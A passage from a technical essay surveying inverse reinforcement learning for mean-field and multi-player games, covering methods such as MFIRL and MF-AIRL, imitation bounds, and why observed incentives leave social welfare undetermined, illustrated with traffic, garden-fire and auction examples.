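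|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.305 | 1.130 | −35.1 | −35.5 | −35.9 |
| Malware | 0.411 | 1.466 | −18.1 | −18.5 | −19.2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 7.089 | 7.550 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Virus | 1.544 | 1.892 | −1.17 | −1.61 | −1.55 |
| Left-right | 0.683 | 0.734 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.55 |

In the investment and malware models, population-level inference had more than three times the policy error of MFIRL, but the returns the population would earn under the true reward were close. In the investment model they differed by about 0.4, less than the variation between runs of population-level inference. A policy can differ a lot from the best one and still have a similar return if the differences are in states where the choice hardly matters or that agents rarely reach. In these models, a planner using the biased reward would have given noticeably different instructions without doing much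 harm.

MFIRL also needed fewer recorded games. One game with 100 agents provides 100 recordings of individuals but only one example of how a population behaves.

A second set of tests used a battle between two groups of 64 agents on a grid. An agent earned 5 for killing an opponent and 0.2 for attacking one, and lost 1 when an opponent attacked or killed it. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for attacking while far from one's own side, so that rewards depended on how the group was distributed. MFIRL was more accurate than population-level inference when each agent had its own reward, and it needed fewer recordings both in that case and when all agents received the group's average reward. The demonstrators in these battles had learned by trial and error, so their behaviour may not have been an exact equilibrium.

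Chen and colleagues conclude that MFIRL suits both cooperative and non-cooperative populations. Its results in the virus and left-right models support this, but the drivers who follow a planner's instructions are a counterexample to the general claim.

### Agents who make mistakes

MFIRL assumes that agents never choose a worse action when a better one is available. If they sometimes do, MFIRL has to treat their mistakes as preferences. MF-AIRL, a second method from the same group, allows for mistakes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present it in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*.

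MF-AIRL assumes that each agent takes the distribution of the others as given and maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is a weight τ times the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. Each agent then has exactly one best policy, and if τ is large enough, the game has exactly one equilibrium. When agents choose only once, the equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones.

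On two roads, the share x on road B satisfies

ln((1 − x)/x) = (cost of B − cost of A)/τ.

Suppose again that the delay is 4x on road B and 1 on road A. With τ = 1, about 38 per cent of drivers take road B, compared with 25 per cent without noise. A learner that assumed exact best responses would set the two delays equal and infer a delay of about 2.7x on road B. A learner given τ can use the formula to recover 4x, but one observation is not enough to find both τ and the delay. MF-AIRL sets τ to 1, which is harmless as long as the scale of the reward is free, because doubling all rewards and τ together leaves behaviour unchanged.

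MF-AIRL fits the reward by training two kinds of network against each other. The first is a policy that generates simulated behaviour. The second contains the candidate reward and is trained to distinguish real steps from simulated ones. As the simulations improve, the second network must use finer differences, and its reward approaches one that explains the real behaviour. Like MFIRL, MF-AIRL holds the population's distribution fixed at its estimate from the data.

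MF-AIRL also splits the learned function into a reward and a second term, g(s′, μ′) − g(s, μ), which depends only on where an agent was and where it ended up. Adding a term of this form to a reward does not change which policies are best. The split is meant to reduce the ambiguity between an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads.

The next table shows the policy errors in the same five models, after a change in how agents move between states. All the demonstrations came from noisy equilibria with τ = 1. The error measures the difference between a selfish agent's best policy under the learned reward and the equilibrium policy under the true reward, so the figures are not comparable with those for MFIRL above.

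| Model | MF-AIRL | MFIRL | Population-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 |
| Virus | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 6.47 |
| Left-right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

MF-AIRL did best in every model. In the last two, MFIRL did slightly worse than population-level inference, so a wrong assumption about noise can reduce accuracy as much as a wrong assumption about incentives. However, MF-AIRL's advantage depends on the data. When the demonstrations came from exact equilibria, MFIRL had the lower error in all five models, though the difference was small in the investment model (0.44 against 0.45). With slight noise (τ = 0.1), MF-AIRL again had the lower error in all five.

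Two more recent papers use entropy differently, in games where the population's distribution stays constant over time. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* starts from a list of features, such as time spent in traffic or tolls paid. It looks for the most random policy that keeps the observed distribution constant and gives an agent the same expected total of every feature as the real agents had. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, the new policy earns exactly as much as the observed one, whatever the weights are. The observed policy was already a best response, so the new one is too, and since it also keeps the distribution constant, it is an equilibrium. How tightly each feature's constraint binds determines that feature's weight in the learned reward.

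The paper's main addition is an infinite list of features, which lets the reward take almost any smooth shape. In a traffic game where drivers' preferences reverse from one state to another, this reduced the error in the recovered policy by more than a factor of ten, compared with a reward that was linear in a short list of features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* extends the approach to agents who care about their long-run average reward and don't discount the future. The usual proof that the calculation converges relies on discounting, so the paper gives a different one. Unlike MFIRL and MF-AIRL, the algorithms in both papers are guaranteed to converge. Both papers also assume that the learner knows the population's distribution exactly.

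### A few players

Machine-learning work on this problem began with a small number of players. In the first version of *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) considered how much regret behaviour leaves instead of whether it is optimal. A player's regret is what it could have gained by deviating. Its payoff is a weighted sum of measurable features, with unknown weights. For a driver, the features could be travel time, distance and the number of junctions.

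Players may coordinate through a signal. At a traffic light, for example, one driver sees green and another sees red. If neither gains by disobeying the light, their joint behaviour is a correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players act independently.

The learner predicts a joint distribution of actions that has no more regret than the real behaviour for all possible weights, including the true ones, which are unknown. Among the distributions that meet this condition, the learner picks the one with the highest entropy. The method assumes only that players prefer less regret to more, not that they are in equilibrium. An extended version by Waugh and colleagues (2013) shows that a small number of observations is enough for accurate predictions, and applies the method to hotel chains entering markets in Texas.

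MA-AIRL, a method from 2019, extended the approach to games over time, with neural networks representing the rewards. According to Fu and colleagues, it assumes a noisy equilibrium in which each player responds to the others with logistic choice probabilities, and it requires the game to have only one equilibrium. The fruit-naming game does not meet this strong requirement. The same rewards are consistent with both players always naming apple and with both always naming banana, so a learner could not tell from a candidate reward which behaviour to predict. The single-agent approach of Fu and colleagues avoids this problem. If the data show both players naming apple, the learner only has to check that apple is the best response to apple.

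Fu and colleagues also used the game of chicken to test what such a learner gets wrong. Two drivers approach a junction, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other −1, and if both swerve, each gets 0. Given an equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, the learner inferred that the first driver gets about 0.26 for swerving and −0.25 for going straight, and that the second gets 0.27 for going straight and −0.23 for swerving, in each case regardless of what the other driver does.

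These rewards predict the observed behaviour perfectly, but they leave out the conflict between the drivers. If a driver who always swerves replaced the second driver, the first would prefer to go straight, but the learned reward predicts that the first would swerve again.

Knowing how payoffs arise can solve this problem in an auction. Fu and colleagues simulated four bidders in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. They learned the first bidder's reward, then replaced the other three with bidders who valued the item less. The first bidder's best strategy was now different and would earn 0.464 on average. A bidder who used a reward learned by a flexible neural network earned 0.366, about the same as one who repeated the old strategy (0.386). But when the learner knew the auction's rules and had to infer only how much the bidder valued the item, the bidder earned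 0.458.

### Imperfect observations

Real data rarely show an exact equilibrium, because people make mistakes and measurements contain errors. The learner therefore needs to measure how far the data are from an equilibrium under each candidate reward.

One common measure comes from a 2015 method by Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, based on inverse variational inequalities. In an equilibrium, no permitted change in a player's action has a positive product with that player's marginal payoff. The method therefore multiplies each player's marginal payoff at the observed actions by the permitted change that gives the largest product, then adds up the results. If the sum is zero, and each player's payoff is concave in its own action, the observed actions are an equilibrium.

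Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, instead add up what each player could actually gain by deviating alone:

loss = Σᵢ max [ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ],

where a is the observed joint action, a₋ᵢ is the others' part of it, and the maximum is over player i's alternatives aᵢ′. In the prisoner's dilemma the loss is 0 when both confess and 2 when both stay silent. MFIRL, apart from its soft responses, uses the same measure with the sign reversed and an average in place of the sum.

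The two measures can give very different results. In the earlier example of two competing firms, the price is 20 − Q, each unit costs 8 and both firms make 4 units in equilibrium. Suppose the data wrongly record 5 units for the first firm. At these outputs and the true parameters, the first firm could gain 1 by cutting back to 4 units, and the second could gain 0.25 by cutting back to 3.5, so the suboptimality loss is 1.25. The firms' marginal profits are −2 and −1. The older method applies these rates all the way down to zero output, which gives 2 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 14.

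When the data contain such errors, the older method can lower its total by choosing parameters that make marginal payoffs almost flat, so that nobody appears to gain much by changing their action, but these parameters predict badly. The suboptimality loss also accounts for how quickly the gains run out. Feik and colleagues prove that it is never larger than the older measure, and that in games whose payoffs pull players back towards equilibrium strongly enough, a small loss guarantees an accurate prediction. If payoffs are linear in each player's own action, as they are for mixed strategies in a finite game, the two measures are identical.

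When payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters, the suboptimality loss is convex in those parameters, so every local minimum is a global minimum. But setting all the parameters to zero would make the loss zero, so the learner has to fix their scale, for example by requiring them to add up to 1.

Feik and colleagues tested both measures on 50 simulated Cournot games with 20 firms selling in seven markets. Each learner saw 20 observations, with demand varying between them, and then predicted the equilibrium under new conditions. Without noise in the observations, both made almost perfect predictions. Once the noise reached about 5 per cent of the size of the firms' output, the older method's errors rose sharply, while those from the suboptimality loss grew slowly. With strong noise, more data made the older method worse. Feik and colleagues point out that even a learner that predicts perfectly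 may have the wrong parameters.

### When everyone uses the learned policy

Many applications need only a policy that imitates the observed agents. The tests of MF-AIRL put a single imitator into a population that behaves like the original one. If every agent uses the learned policy, the population may change, and the policy may no longer be a best response to it.

Ramponi and colleagues introduced the Nash imitation gap to measure this. If everyone uses the learned policy π, the gap is

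max J(Φ(π), π′) − J(Φ(π), π),

where Φ(π) is again the sequence of distributions that π produces, and the maximum is over π′. It is the most that one agent could gain by leaving a population of imitators. It is zero exactly when the learned policy is an equilibrium, so it does not measure welfare. In the population version of the prisoner's dilemma, the gap is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

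The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, in which the learner copies the actions it sees in each state. Let ε be the largest error in its action probabilities at any time step, after averaging over the states that the real agents visit at that step. If the population affects rewards but not transitions, the gap is at most a constant times H²ε, where H is the number of time steps. The bound for a single agent also grows with H².

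If the population also affects transitions, the best bound that Ramponi and colleagues could prove grows exponentially with H. The reason is a feedback loop. Let dₜ be the difference between the imitators' distribution and the original one at time t, and let L measure how strongly the distribution affects transitions. Then

dₜ₊₁ ≤ dₜ + L dₜ + ε.

At each step, the existing difference carries over and changes how agents move, and new errors add to it. In the epidemic model, imitators who go out slightly too often raise the infected share, which infects more people in the next period even if nobody makes another mistake. If each step multiplies the existing difference by at most 1 + L and adds at most ε, the difference after t steps can be as large as ε((1 + L)ᵗ − 1)/L. With L = 0.1 and 50 steps, this is about 1,160ε, compared with 50ε when L = 0.

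Ramponi and colleagues illustrate the loop with a game that has a safe state and a bad one. Everyone starts in the safe state, and nobody can leave the bad one, which gives a reward of −1 per period. A careless action always leads to the bad state. A careful action leads there with a probability of L times the share of the population already in it, up to a maximum of 1. The original agents are always careful, so none of them leaves the safe state.

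Suppose that L = 1 and that an imitator is careless 1 per cent of the time. A single imitator among careful agents has a 10 per cent chance of being in the bad state after ten steps. If everyone is an imitator, almost the whole population is in the bad state by then, and each imitator loses 3.6 on average over the first ten periods, while the original agents lose nothing.

But the Nash imitation gap is only about 0.19, because a perfectly careful agent among the imitators would soon end up in the bad state too. In their simulations, Ramponi and colleagues treat the whole loss of 3.6 as the gap, which would be right only if a careful agent could stay safe. In a longer game the loss grows by 1 per period, while the true gap stays at about 0.19. The imitators are therefore close to an equilibrium, but one that leaves them far worse off than the population they were copying. The example also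 does not show that the gap can grow exponentially. Ramponi and colleagues say they do not know whether their bound is tight, so the bound suggests that imitation is harder in such games but does not prove it.

They also give a bound that grows only with H², in which the error is instead the difference between what the original population did and what a population of imitators would do. This difference already includes the feedback, so it can be large even when ε is small. To reduce it, the learner has to account for how its policy changes the population, which makes the task a mean-field control problem. The learner then acts as a planner that tries to reproduce the observed behaviour instead of maximising welfare. Ramponi and colleagues left the design of a practical algorithm to later work.

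*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends these bounds to populations that face shared random shocks, such as a change in the weather. Agents then have to react to where the others are, and the bound for behavioural cloning grows faster the more strongly they react. But a single imitator among the original agents loses at most a constant times H²ε, however strongly the population affects rewards or transitions. It can therefore get almost as much reward as the agents it copies, even if its policy would be far from an equilibrium if everyone used it.

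With finitely many players, even perfect imitation of the players may not be enough. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that a learned policy can exactly match the experts' distribution of behaviour at every step and still leave a player with a gain from deviating that grows in proportion to H. In a small game, a player who deviates can lead everyone into situations that the experts never reached, and the data do not show how the others should respond there. If the experts would have punished the deviation and the imitators do not, the player gains by deviating. Later work, such as *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), tries to reduce this gain directly, and some algorithms let the learner interact with the experts instead of relying on fixed recordings.

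## Does knowing every player's incentives reveal what is best for the group?

Knowing every player's incentives does not reveal what is best for the group unless we assume more about the payoffs. A selfish player's incentives are the gains and losses it would get by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. Each gain or loss is the difference between two of the player's payoffs, so non-strategic terms, which depend only on what the others do, cancel. Those terms still count in full towards social welfare, so an observer could measure every gain and loss perfectly and not know which outcome is best for the group.

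### Same incentives, different optimum

Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to burn their garden waste or take it to the dump. Burning saves a trip, which adds 1 to the payoff of whoever burns. In the first version, the smoke also lowers the other neighbour's payoff by 2. In the second version, the smoke is harmless, so each neighbour's payoff is 2 higher than in the first version whenever the other burns.

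| | Payoffs if smoke is harmful | Total | Payoffs if smoke is harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither burns | 2, 2 | 4 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Only the second burns | 0, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Only the first burns | 3, 0 | 3 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| Both burn | 1, 1 | 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |

In both versions, burning gains a neighbour 1 whatever the other does, so both always burn. If the smoke is harmful, this is a prisoner's dilemma and two fires are the worst outcome for the pair, but if the smoke is harmless, two fires are the best outcome. Someone who sees only the fires cannot tell which game the neighbours are playing.

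The two-road network has the same problem. Add kx to every driver's cost, whichever road the driver takes, where x is still the share of drivers on road B. If k is positive, road B might run past the houses where all the drivers live. If k is negative, road A might, since a cost of 1 − x for everyone is the same as k = −1 plus a constant. No single driver can change x noticeably, so the extra cost does not affect anyone's choice of road, and x stays at 1/2. The average cost is now

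1 − x + 2x² + kx,

which is lowest at x = (1 − k)/4.

| k | Share on B in equilibrium | Share on B at the optimum | Average cost in equilibrium | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 1 |

A planner who ignored the extra term would move traffic to x = 1/4. If k is 1, this lowers the average cost from 3/2 to 9/8, though closing road B would be better still. If k is −1, it raises the average cost from 1/2 to 5/8.

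In a finite game with at least two players, adding non-strategic terms to the payoffs can make any outcome the social optimum. For any chosen outcome, we can give each player a bonus M whenever all the *other* players take their actions from that outcome. No player can affect its own bonus, so the equilibria do not change. At the chosen outcome, all n players receive the bonus. If exactly one player deviates, only that player receives it, because every other player has an opponent who deviated. If two or more deviate, no one receives it. The total bonus is therefore at least (n − 1)M higher at the chosen outcome than at any other, and a large enough M makes the chosen outcome the social optimum.

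### How much of a game do incentives leave out?

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) identifies exactly which part of a game the players' incentives do not determine. It represents a finite game as a graph in which each joint strategy is a point, and a line connects two points if they differ in only one player's strategy. The number on the line is what that player gains by switching. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) calls these numbers the deviation flow. Two games with the same deviation flow have the same equilibria, including mixed and correlated ones.

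Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game is the sum of three parts, and that there is only one way to split it:

- In the potential part, all the gains come from a single function, as in a potential game.
- In the harmonic part, the gains run in circles, as in matching pennies.
- In the nonstrategic part, all the gains are zero.

The nonstrategic part of a player's payoff is that payoff averaged over the player's own actions, with the others' actions held fixed. When smoke is harmful, for instance, a neighbour gets 2 or 3 if the other does not burn, which averages 5/2, and 0 or 1 if the other does, which averages 1/2.

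| | Other does not burn | Other burns |
|---|---|---|
| Does not burn | 2 = −1/2 + 5/2 | 0 = −1/2 + 1/2 |
| Burns | 3 = 1/2 + 5/2 | 1 = 1/2 + 1/2 |

Only the first number in each sum affects behaviour, and it depends on the player's own action alone. Without the second number there would be no dilemma, because the neighbours would not affect each other and burning would be best for both.

A learner that sets the unseen, nonstrategic part of the payoffs to zero is still making an assumption about welfare. Without this part of the stag hunt, each hunter would get 1/2 instead of 4 if both hunted stag, and 3/2 instead of 3 if both hunted hare. A learner that relied on these numbers would recommend that both hunt hare, although both hunters prefer hunting stag together.

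A game with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs, and therefore eight dimensions. The potential part takes up three, the harmonic part one and the nonstrategic part four, so perfect knowledge of the incentives leaves half of the game undetermined. If every player has h actions, the undetermined share is 1/h, which shrinks as h grows. The argument with bonuses still works, because it needs only one term per player.

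Candogan and colleagues also show that in any finite game with at least one pure-strategy equilibrium, changing only the nonstrategic part of the payoffs can make the pure equilibria exactly the Pareto-efficient outcomes. They first shift payoffs so that every player gets zero at every pure equilibrium. Then they subtract a large amount from a player's payoff wherever the other players' actions are not part of any pure equilibrium. Every outcome that is not a pure equilibrium then gives no player more than zero and at least one player less. So we can never establish from the players' incentives alone that the pure equilibria are inefficient, even when the inefficiency is severe.

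The size of the nonstrategic part depends partly on convention. If the neighbours could burn waste either behind the shed or beside it, with the same payoffs, burning would count twice in the average and 5/2 would become 8/3. *Decomposition of games* (2019) shows that transforming a game and then splitting it may not give the same result as splitting it first and then transforming it, and defines a wider class of decompositions to deal with this. But under any convention, a player's incentives do not reveal the terms in their payoff that depend only on the others' actions.

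### Why noise and large populations do not help

The frequencies of a noisy player's actions show how large its gains are, but not the non-strategic terms in its payoffs. A logit player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the action's payoff and λ measures how precisely the player chooses. Adding the same term to every action's payoff multiplies each exp(λu) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

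*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) develops two methods for inferring payoffs in games such as two drivers meeting at a junction without signals. One assumes a correlated equilibrium, and the other assumes that the drivers keep responding, with some noise, to each other's last action. In the game of chicken from the previous section, a driver who goes straight instead of swerving gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 9 if the other goes straight. The first method uses only the ratio of these two numbers, 1/9, and the second uses only the numbers themselves and the level of noise. If each driver also got a fright whenever the other went straight, whatever they did themselves, neither number would change, so both methods would give the same results as before.

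In a mean-field game, any part of the reward that depends only on the population's distribution is non-strategic. One of the models that Chen and colleagues used to test MFIRL contains such a term. A firm whose product has quality s, from 0 to 9, receives

0.03s − cm − 0.2a

in each period, where m is the average quality in the market and a is 1 if the firm invests and 0 if it does not. Chen and colleagues set c to 0.2. MFIRL compares the observed firms with a firm that best responds to the same market, so the term −cm is equal on both sides and cancels. The demonstrations carry no information about c.

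The social optimum depends on c, because the average reward per period is (0.03 − c)m minus 0.2 times the share of firms that invest. With c = 0.2, a higher m lowers the average reward. Quality never falls in this model, so the social optimum is for no firm ever to invest. The firms do invest, because each one ignores its effect on m. For a firm with quality 0, investing in the first period costs 0.2 and raises its quality by 2 on average, which is worth about 2.3 to the firm over the rest of the game.

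If c were zero, the same behaviour would be socially optimal. Firms could otherwise affect each other only through average quality, because improvement becomes slower once the average reaches 4. But the average starts at 4.5 and never falls, so improvement is always slow whatever the firms do. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether investment is best for the industry or pure waste. Chen and colleagues nevertheless scored the learned rewards by the social optimum they lead to. Any success at recovering the effect of c on that optimum must come from how the neural network happens to settle what the data do not determine.

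Population-level inference does give an answer in such cases, but only because it assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal for the group. A population-level learner that knew both travel times in the two-road network would infer k = −1, because that value makes the observed traffic optimal.

### When a small group meets again

A term that is non-strategic in a single round can still affect behaviour if the same few players meet repeatedly. Suppose the two neighbours choose each week whether to burn, and discount next week's payoff by a factor γ. They agree to stop burning, but each will resume permanently if the other ever lights a fire.

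If the smoke is harmful, keeping the agreement is worth 2 a week. Breaking it is worth 3 in the first week and 1 a week after that. Keeping it is at least as good when

2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3 + γ/(1 − γ),

which means γ ≥ 1/2. If the smoke is harmless, breaking the agreement is worth 3 every week, because the other neighbour's fires are no punishment. No value of γ makes the agreement hold. An observer who sees selfish neighbours go without fires for years, each ready to retaliate, can conclude that the smoke bothers them. (Fires every week would prove nothing, because always burning is an equilibrium in both versions.)

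The smoke matters here because lighting a fire today changes what the other neighbour does next week. The same can happen without threats if players respond to a shared state. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies games in which the next state depends on everyone's actions and each player's policy depends on the state. One player can therefore influence what the others do later, and so has a reason to care about terms that depend on the others' actions.

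This effect shrinks as the population grows. With the 100 firms in Chen and colleagues' tests, a firm that raises its quality by 1 raises the average by 0.01. This lowers its payoff by 0.002 per period through c, compared with a direct gain of 0.03. With a million firms, the loss would be 0.0000002.

### What one equilibrium leaves open

So far the observer has known every gain in the game. An observer who sees only one equilibrium learns much less, because it shows only that no player gains by leaving that equilibrium.

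Suppose an observer sees two hunters both hunting stag. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that this implies only that neither hunter would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The feasible reward set does not restrict what the hunters get when both hunt hare, or what a hunter gets from stag when the other hunts hare. They give two example rewards from the set. Under one, stag is the best choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Under the other, the game gains two new equilibria in which the hunters do different things. Hunting stag together would still be an equilibrium even if hunting hare together were worth 100 to each hunter.

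For games over time, Freihaut and Ramponi describe the feasible set when the players use pure strategies. Let V(s) be any function of the state, which may differ between players. When the others play their equilibrium actions, player i's reward must have the form

Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − (a penalty if player i deviates),

where a is the joint action and the penalty is zero or positive. When any of the others deviates, the reward can be anything. (Their lemma as written applies the formula without the penalty there as well, but this contradicts their own stag-hunt example.) The free function V is familiar from inverse learning with a single agent. The unrestricted rewards are new, and they cover most of the joint actions in a game with many players.

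Freihaut and Ramponi also bound how much data a learner needs to estimate this set. Their bound grows with the number of joint actions, which is 100,000 for five players with ten actions each. They count a learned reward as accurate if an equilibrium under it is nearly an equilibrium under the true reward. A learned reward can meet this standard perfectly and still be completely wrong about welfare, as the neighbours' two games show.

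In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) ask how many observations it takes to learn the whole feasible set in a two-player game. They prefer the set to a single estimate because an analyst with the whole set can decide later how to choose from it, and can add whatever is known about the application.

They find that exact equilibria can be impossible to learn from. Suppose a commuter takes the train on each of 100 observed days, while everyone else does the same thing every day. If the commuter always takes the train, the train must be at least as good as the car. If the commuter drives one day in a thousand, the two must be *exactly* equally good, because in an equilibrium the commuter would never choose the worse one. The data can hardly distinguish these cases, since a commuter who drives one day in a thousand has a 90 per cent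 chance of taking the train on all 100 days. But the feasible sets of payoffs are far apart, because the first includes payoffs under which the train is much better. Making the car days rarer makes the cases even harder to tell apart without bringing the sets closer.

The problem becomes solvable if the learner knows that every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1 per cent, it takes about 300 observations to be 95 per cent sure of seeing a given action at least once. After that, the number of observations needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error in the payoffs, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also obtain optimal rates for players who are only approximately in equilibrium. That case requires no minimum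 probability, but it takes more data the closer the approximation is to an exact equilibrium.

More data make the estimate of the set more accurate but do not shrink the set itself. Barbara and colleagues suggest narrowing it afterwards with knowledge of the game's structure, such as that the game is symmetric or has a potential. Neither fact would show what is best for the two neighbours as a group, because their game is symmetric and has a potential whether or not the smoke is harmful.

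*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows when behaviour determines the payoffs in one special case, where two players have exactly opposed interests and choose noisily, in a quantal response equilibrium. The ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference in their average payoffs against the opponent's actual play. A player with m actions gives m − 1 such differences, and an opponent with n actions gives n − 1. This makes m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs, or four equations for nine payoffs in rock-paper-scissors. The equations can determine the payoffs only if the payoffs are a weighted sum of at most m + n − 2 known features. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique exactly when enough of the equations are independent. Otherwise, they estimate the set of weights that fit the equations.

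In a zero-sum game, non-strategic terms affect behaviour, so we can detect them. If player 1 received a bonus whenever player 2 chose a certain action, player 2 would lose the same amount and would choose that action less often. But because the payoffs always sum to zero, every outcome is equally good for the pair, so there is nothing left to learn about social welfare.

A general two-player game with two actions each has eight payoffs, and one noisy equilibrium gives only two equations for them. The players' incentives consist of four numbers, which an observer could learn by watching the players under other conditions, for example with an opponent who behaves differently. The other four numbers needed to determine the payoffs are non-strategic, and no amount of such observation reveals them.

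### Learning enough to predict responses

An observer who only wants to predict how someone will respond may not need to know that person's true rewards. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, call this weaker goal strategic identifiability. They study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who plan patrols and poachers who choose where to hunt. The leader knows its own reward and wants to learn the follower's reward well enough to choose a good policy.

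Watching responses to a single policy may not reveal even the players' incentives. Suppose rangers spend half their time in the north of a park and half in the south. One kind of poacher doesn't care where the rangers are. Another kind loses 1 in the part with rangers and gains 1 in the other. Both kinds expect zero on average in either part, so both split their visits evenly. If the rangers moved north for good, the first kind would carry on as before and the second would mostly go south. The rangers cannot tell which kind they face from responses to the original patrols. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single policy is enough, even with infinitely many observations.

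Their solution is for the leader to experiment. After an initial round of trials, the leader repeatedly chooses the policy whose response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the follower's reward. If that reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the leader's expected loss from relying on the estimate after K observed responses is roughly proportional to √(d/K), so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the loss. Bergerault and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulated anti-poaching game, the method did about as well as, or better than, methods given observations of an equilibrium. But the initial round can be long, because the number of trials their guarantee requires grows exponentially with how precisely the follower responds. The theory covers only games without states.

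The goal is attainable because it doesn't depend on the part of the follower's reward that behaviour can't reveal. The follower's responses determine its reward only up to terms that depend on the leader's action alone. Suppose that northern patrols also close a path that the poachers' families use. The closure harms the families wherever the poachers hunt, so the poachers' responses to patrols won't reveal it. The rangers can still find the best way to protect the animals. But if the park authority also cares about the families, it can't tell from the poachers' behaviour whether the northern patrols do more good than harm.

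### What would fill the gap?

The simplest remedy is to assume that each player's reward depends only on its own state and action. Others can then affect a player only by changing its state, and a planner who knows how that happens can calculate the whole externality. In the epidemic model, suppose people start to stay at home when a fifth of the population is infected, which makes the risk of going out 10 per cent. They must regard an infection as about ten times as bad as a missed outing. With that figure and the rate at which the disease spreads, a planner can compare policies. However, the calculation leaves out how people feel about *other* people's infections. Adding a term proportional to the infected share of the population to each person's reward would change the best policy without changing anyone's decision to go out.

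The assumption is more plausible for drivers who mainly want to arrive early than for residents who breathe the fumes, and it is false by construction in the investment model. Leaving the population's distribution out of the features builds the assumption into a learner, and this can go unnoticed. A similar assumption is that all the players share one payoff. Any term that depends on one player's action then also appears in that player's own payoff, so complete knowledge of the incentives determines the common payoff up to a constant.

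Another possibility is to ask people. A driver can compare two situations in which they take road A themselves but the share of others on road B is 1/2 in one and 1/4 in the other. If the driver would accept a trip up to a quarter of an hour longer in the second situation, then k/4 = 1/4 and k = 1. This comparison changes what others do while keeping the driver's own road the same, which a choice between roads cannot do. However, drivers lose nothing by answering falsely. Those who expect to keep their place on road B, for instance, have a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike traffic there.

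Choices between arrangements for the whole group have real consequences and can still reveal non-strategic terms, because they change everyone's behaviour at once. Suppose the drivers vote on a rule that limits road B to a quarter of them, chosen by a daily lottery. The expected cost of a trip is 1 + k/2 without the rule and 7/8 + k/4 with it, so selfish drivers vote for the rule if k is greater than −1/2. If the rule came with a fee, the highest fee they would accept is 1/8 + k/4, so a highest fee of 3/8 would imply that k = 1. Moving house is a similar choice, since a family that picks a quieter town also picks how its new neighbours behave.

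The calculation from the vote assumes that all the drivers have the same k. If k differs between drivers, a majority can vote for a rule that helps each of its members slightly and harms the other drivers a great deal, and the vote count does not show how much anyone gains or loses.

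## Can an observer tell selfish play from cooperation?

The learners described so far assume that agents either are selfish or share an objective. People are often somewhere in between, so a learner might instead try to infer how much they care about each other, but it usually can't do this from behaviour under only one set of conditions.

Suppose that each driver in the two-road network gives the delay they cause to others a weight κ relative to their own delay. Selfish drivers have κ = 0, while drivers with κ = 1 count everyone's time equally, as a planner would. If road B costs θx, each driver on it causes others as much delay as they bear themselves, so drivers fill road B until

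θ(1 + κ)x = 1.

Half of them take road B both when θ = 2 and κ = 0 and when θ = 1 and κ = 1. The observer learns only that θ(1 + κ) = 2. Population-level inference amounts to assuming that κ = 1. As before, changing road A's cost to another constant doesn't distinguish these cases.

Timing a few trips on road B would reveal θ, and therefore κ. If that is impossible, the observer needs a change that affects a driver's own delay and the delay they cause to others in different proportions. For example, a company might send a volume z of empty driverless vans down road B, and nobody minds if they arrive late. The vans slow every driver, but they do not add to the number of people whom each driver delays. The condition becomes

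θ(x + z) + κθx = 1.

| Volume z of empty vans | Share on B if selfish (θ = 2) | Share on B if cooperative (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Each van on road B displaces 1/(1 + κ) drivers. Selfish drivers leave the road until its travel time is back to 1, so one driver leaves for each van. When drivers cooperate, fewer than one leaves for each van, because each remaining driver delays fewer people as others leave.

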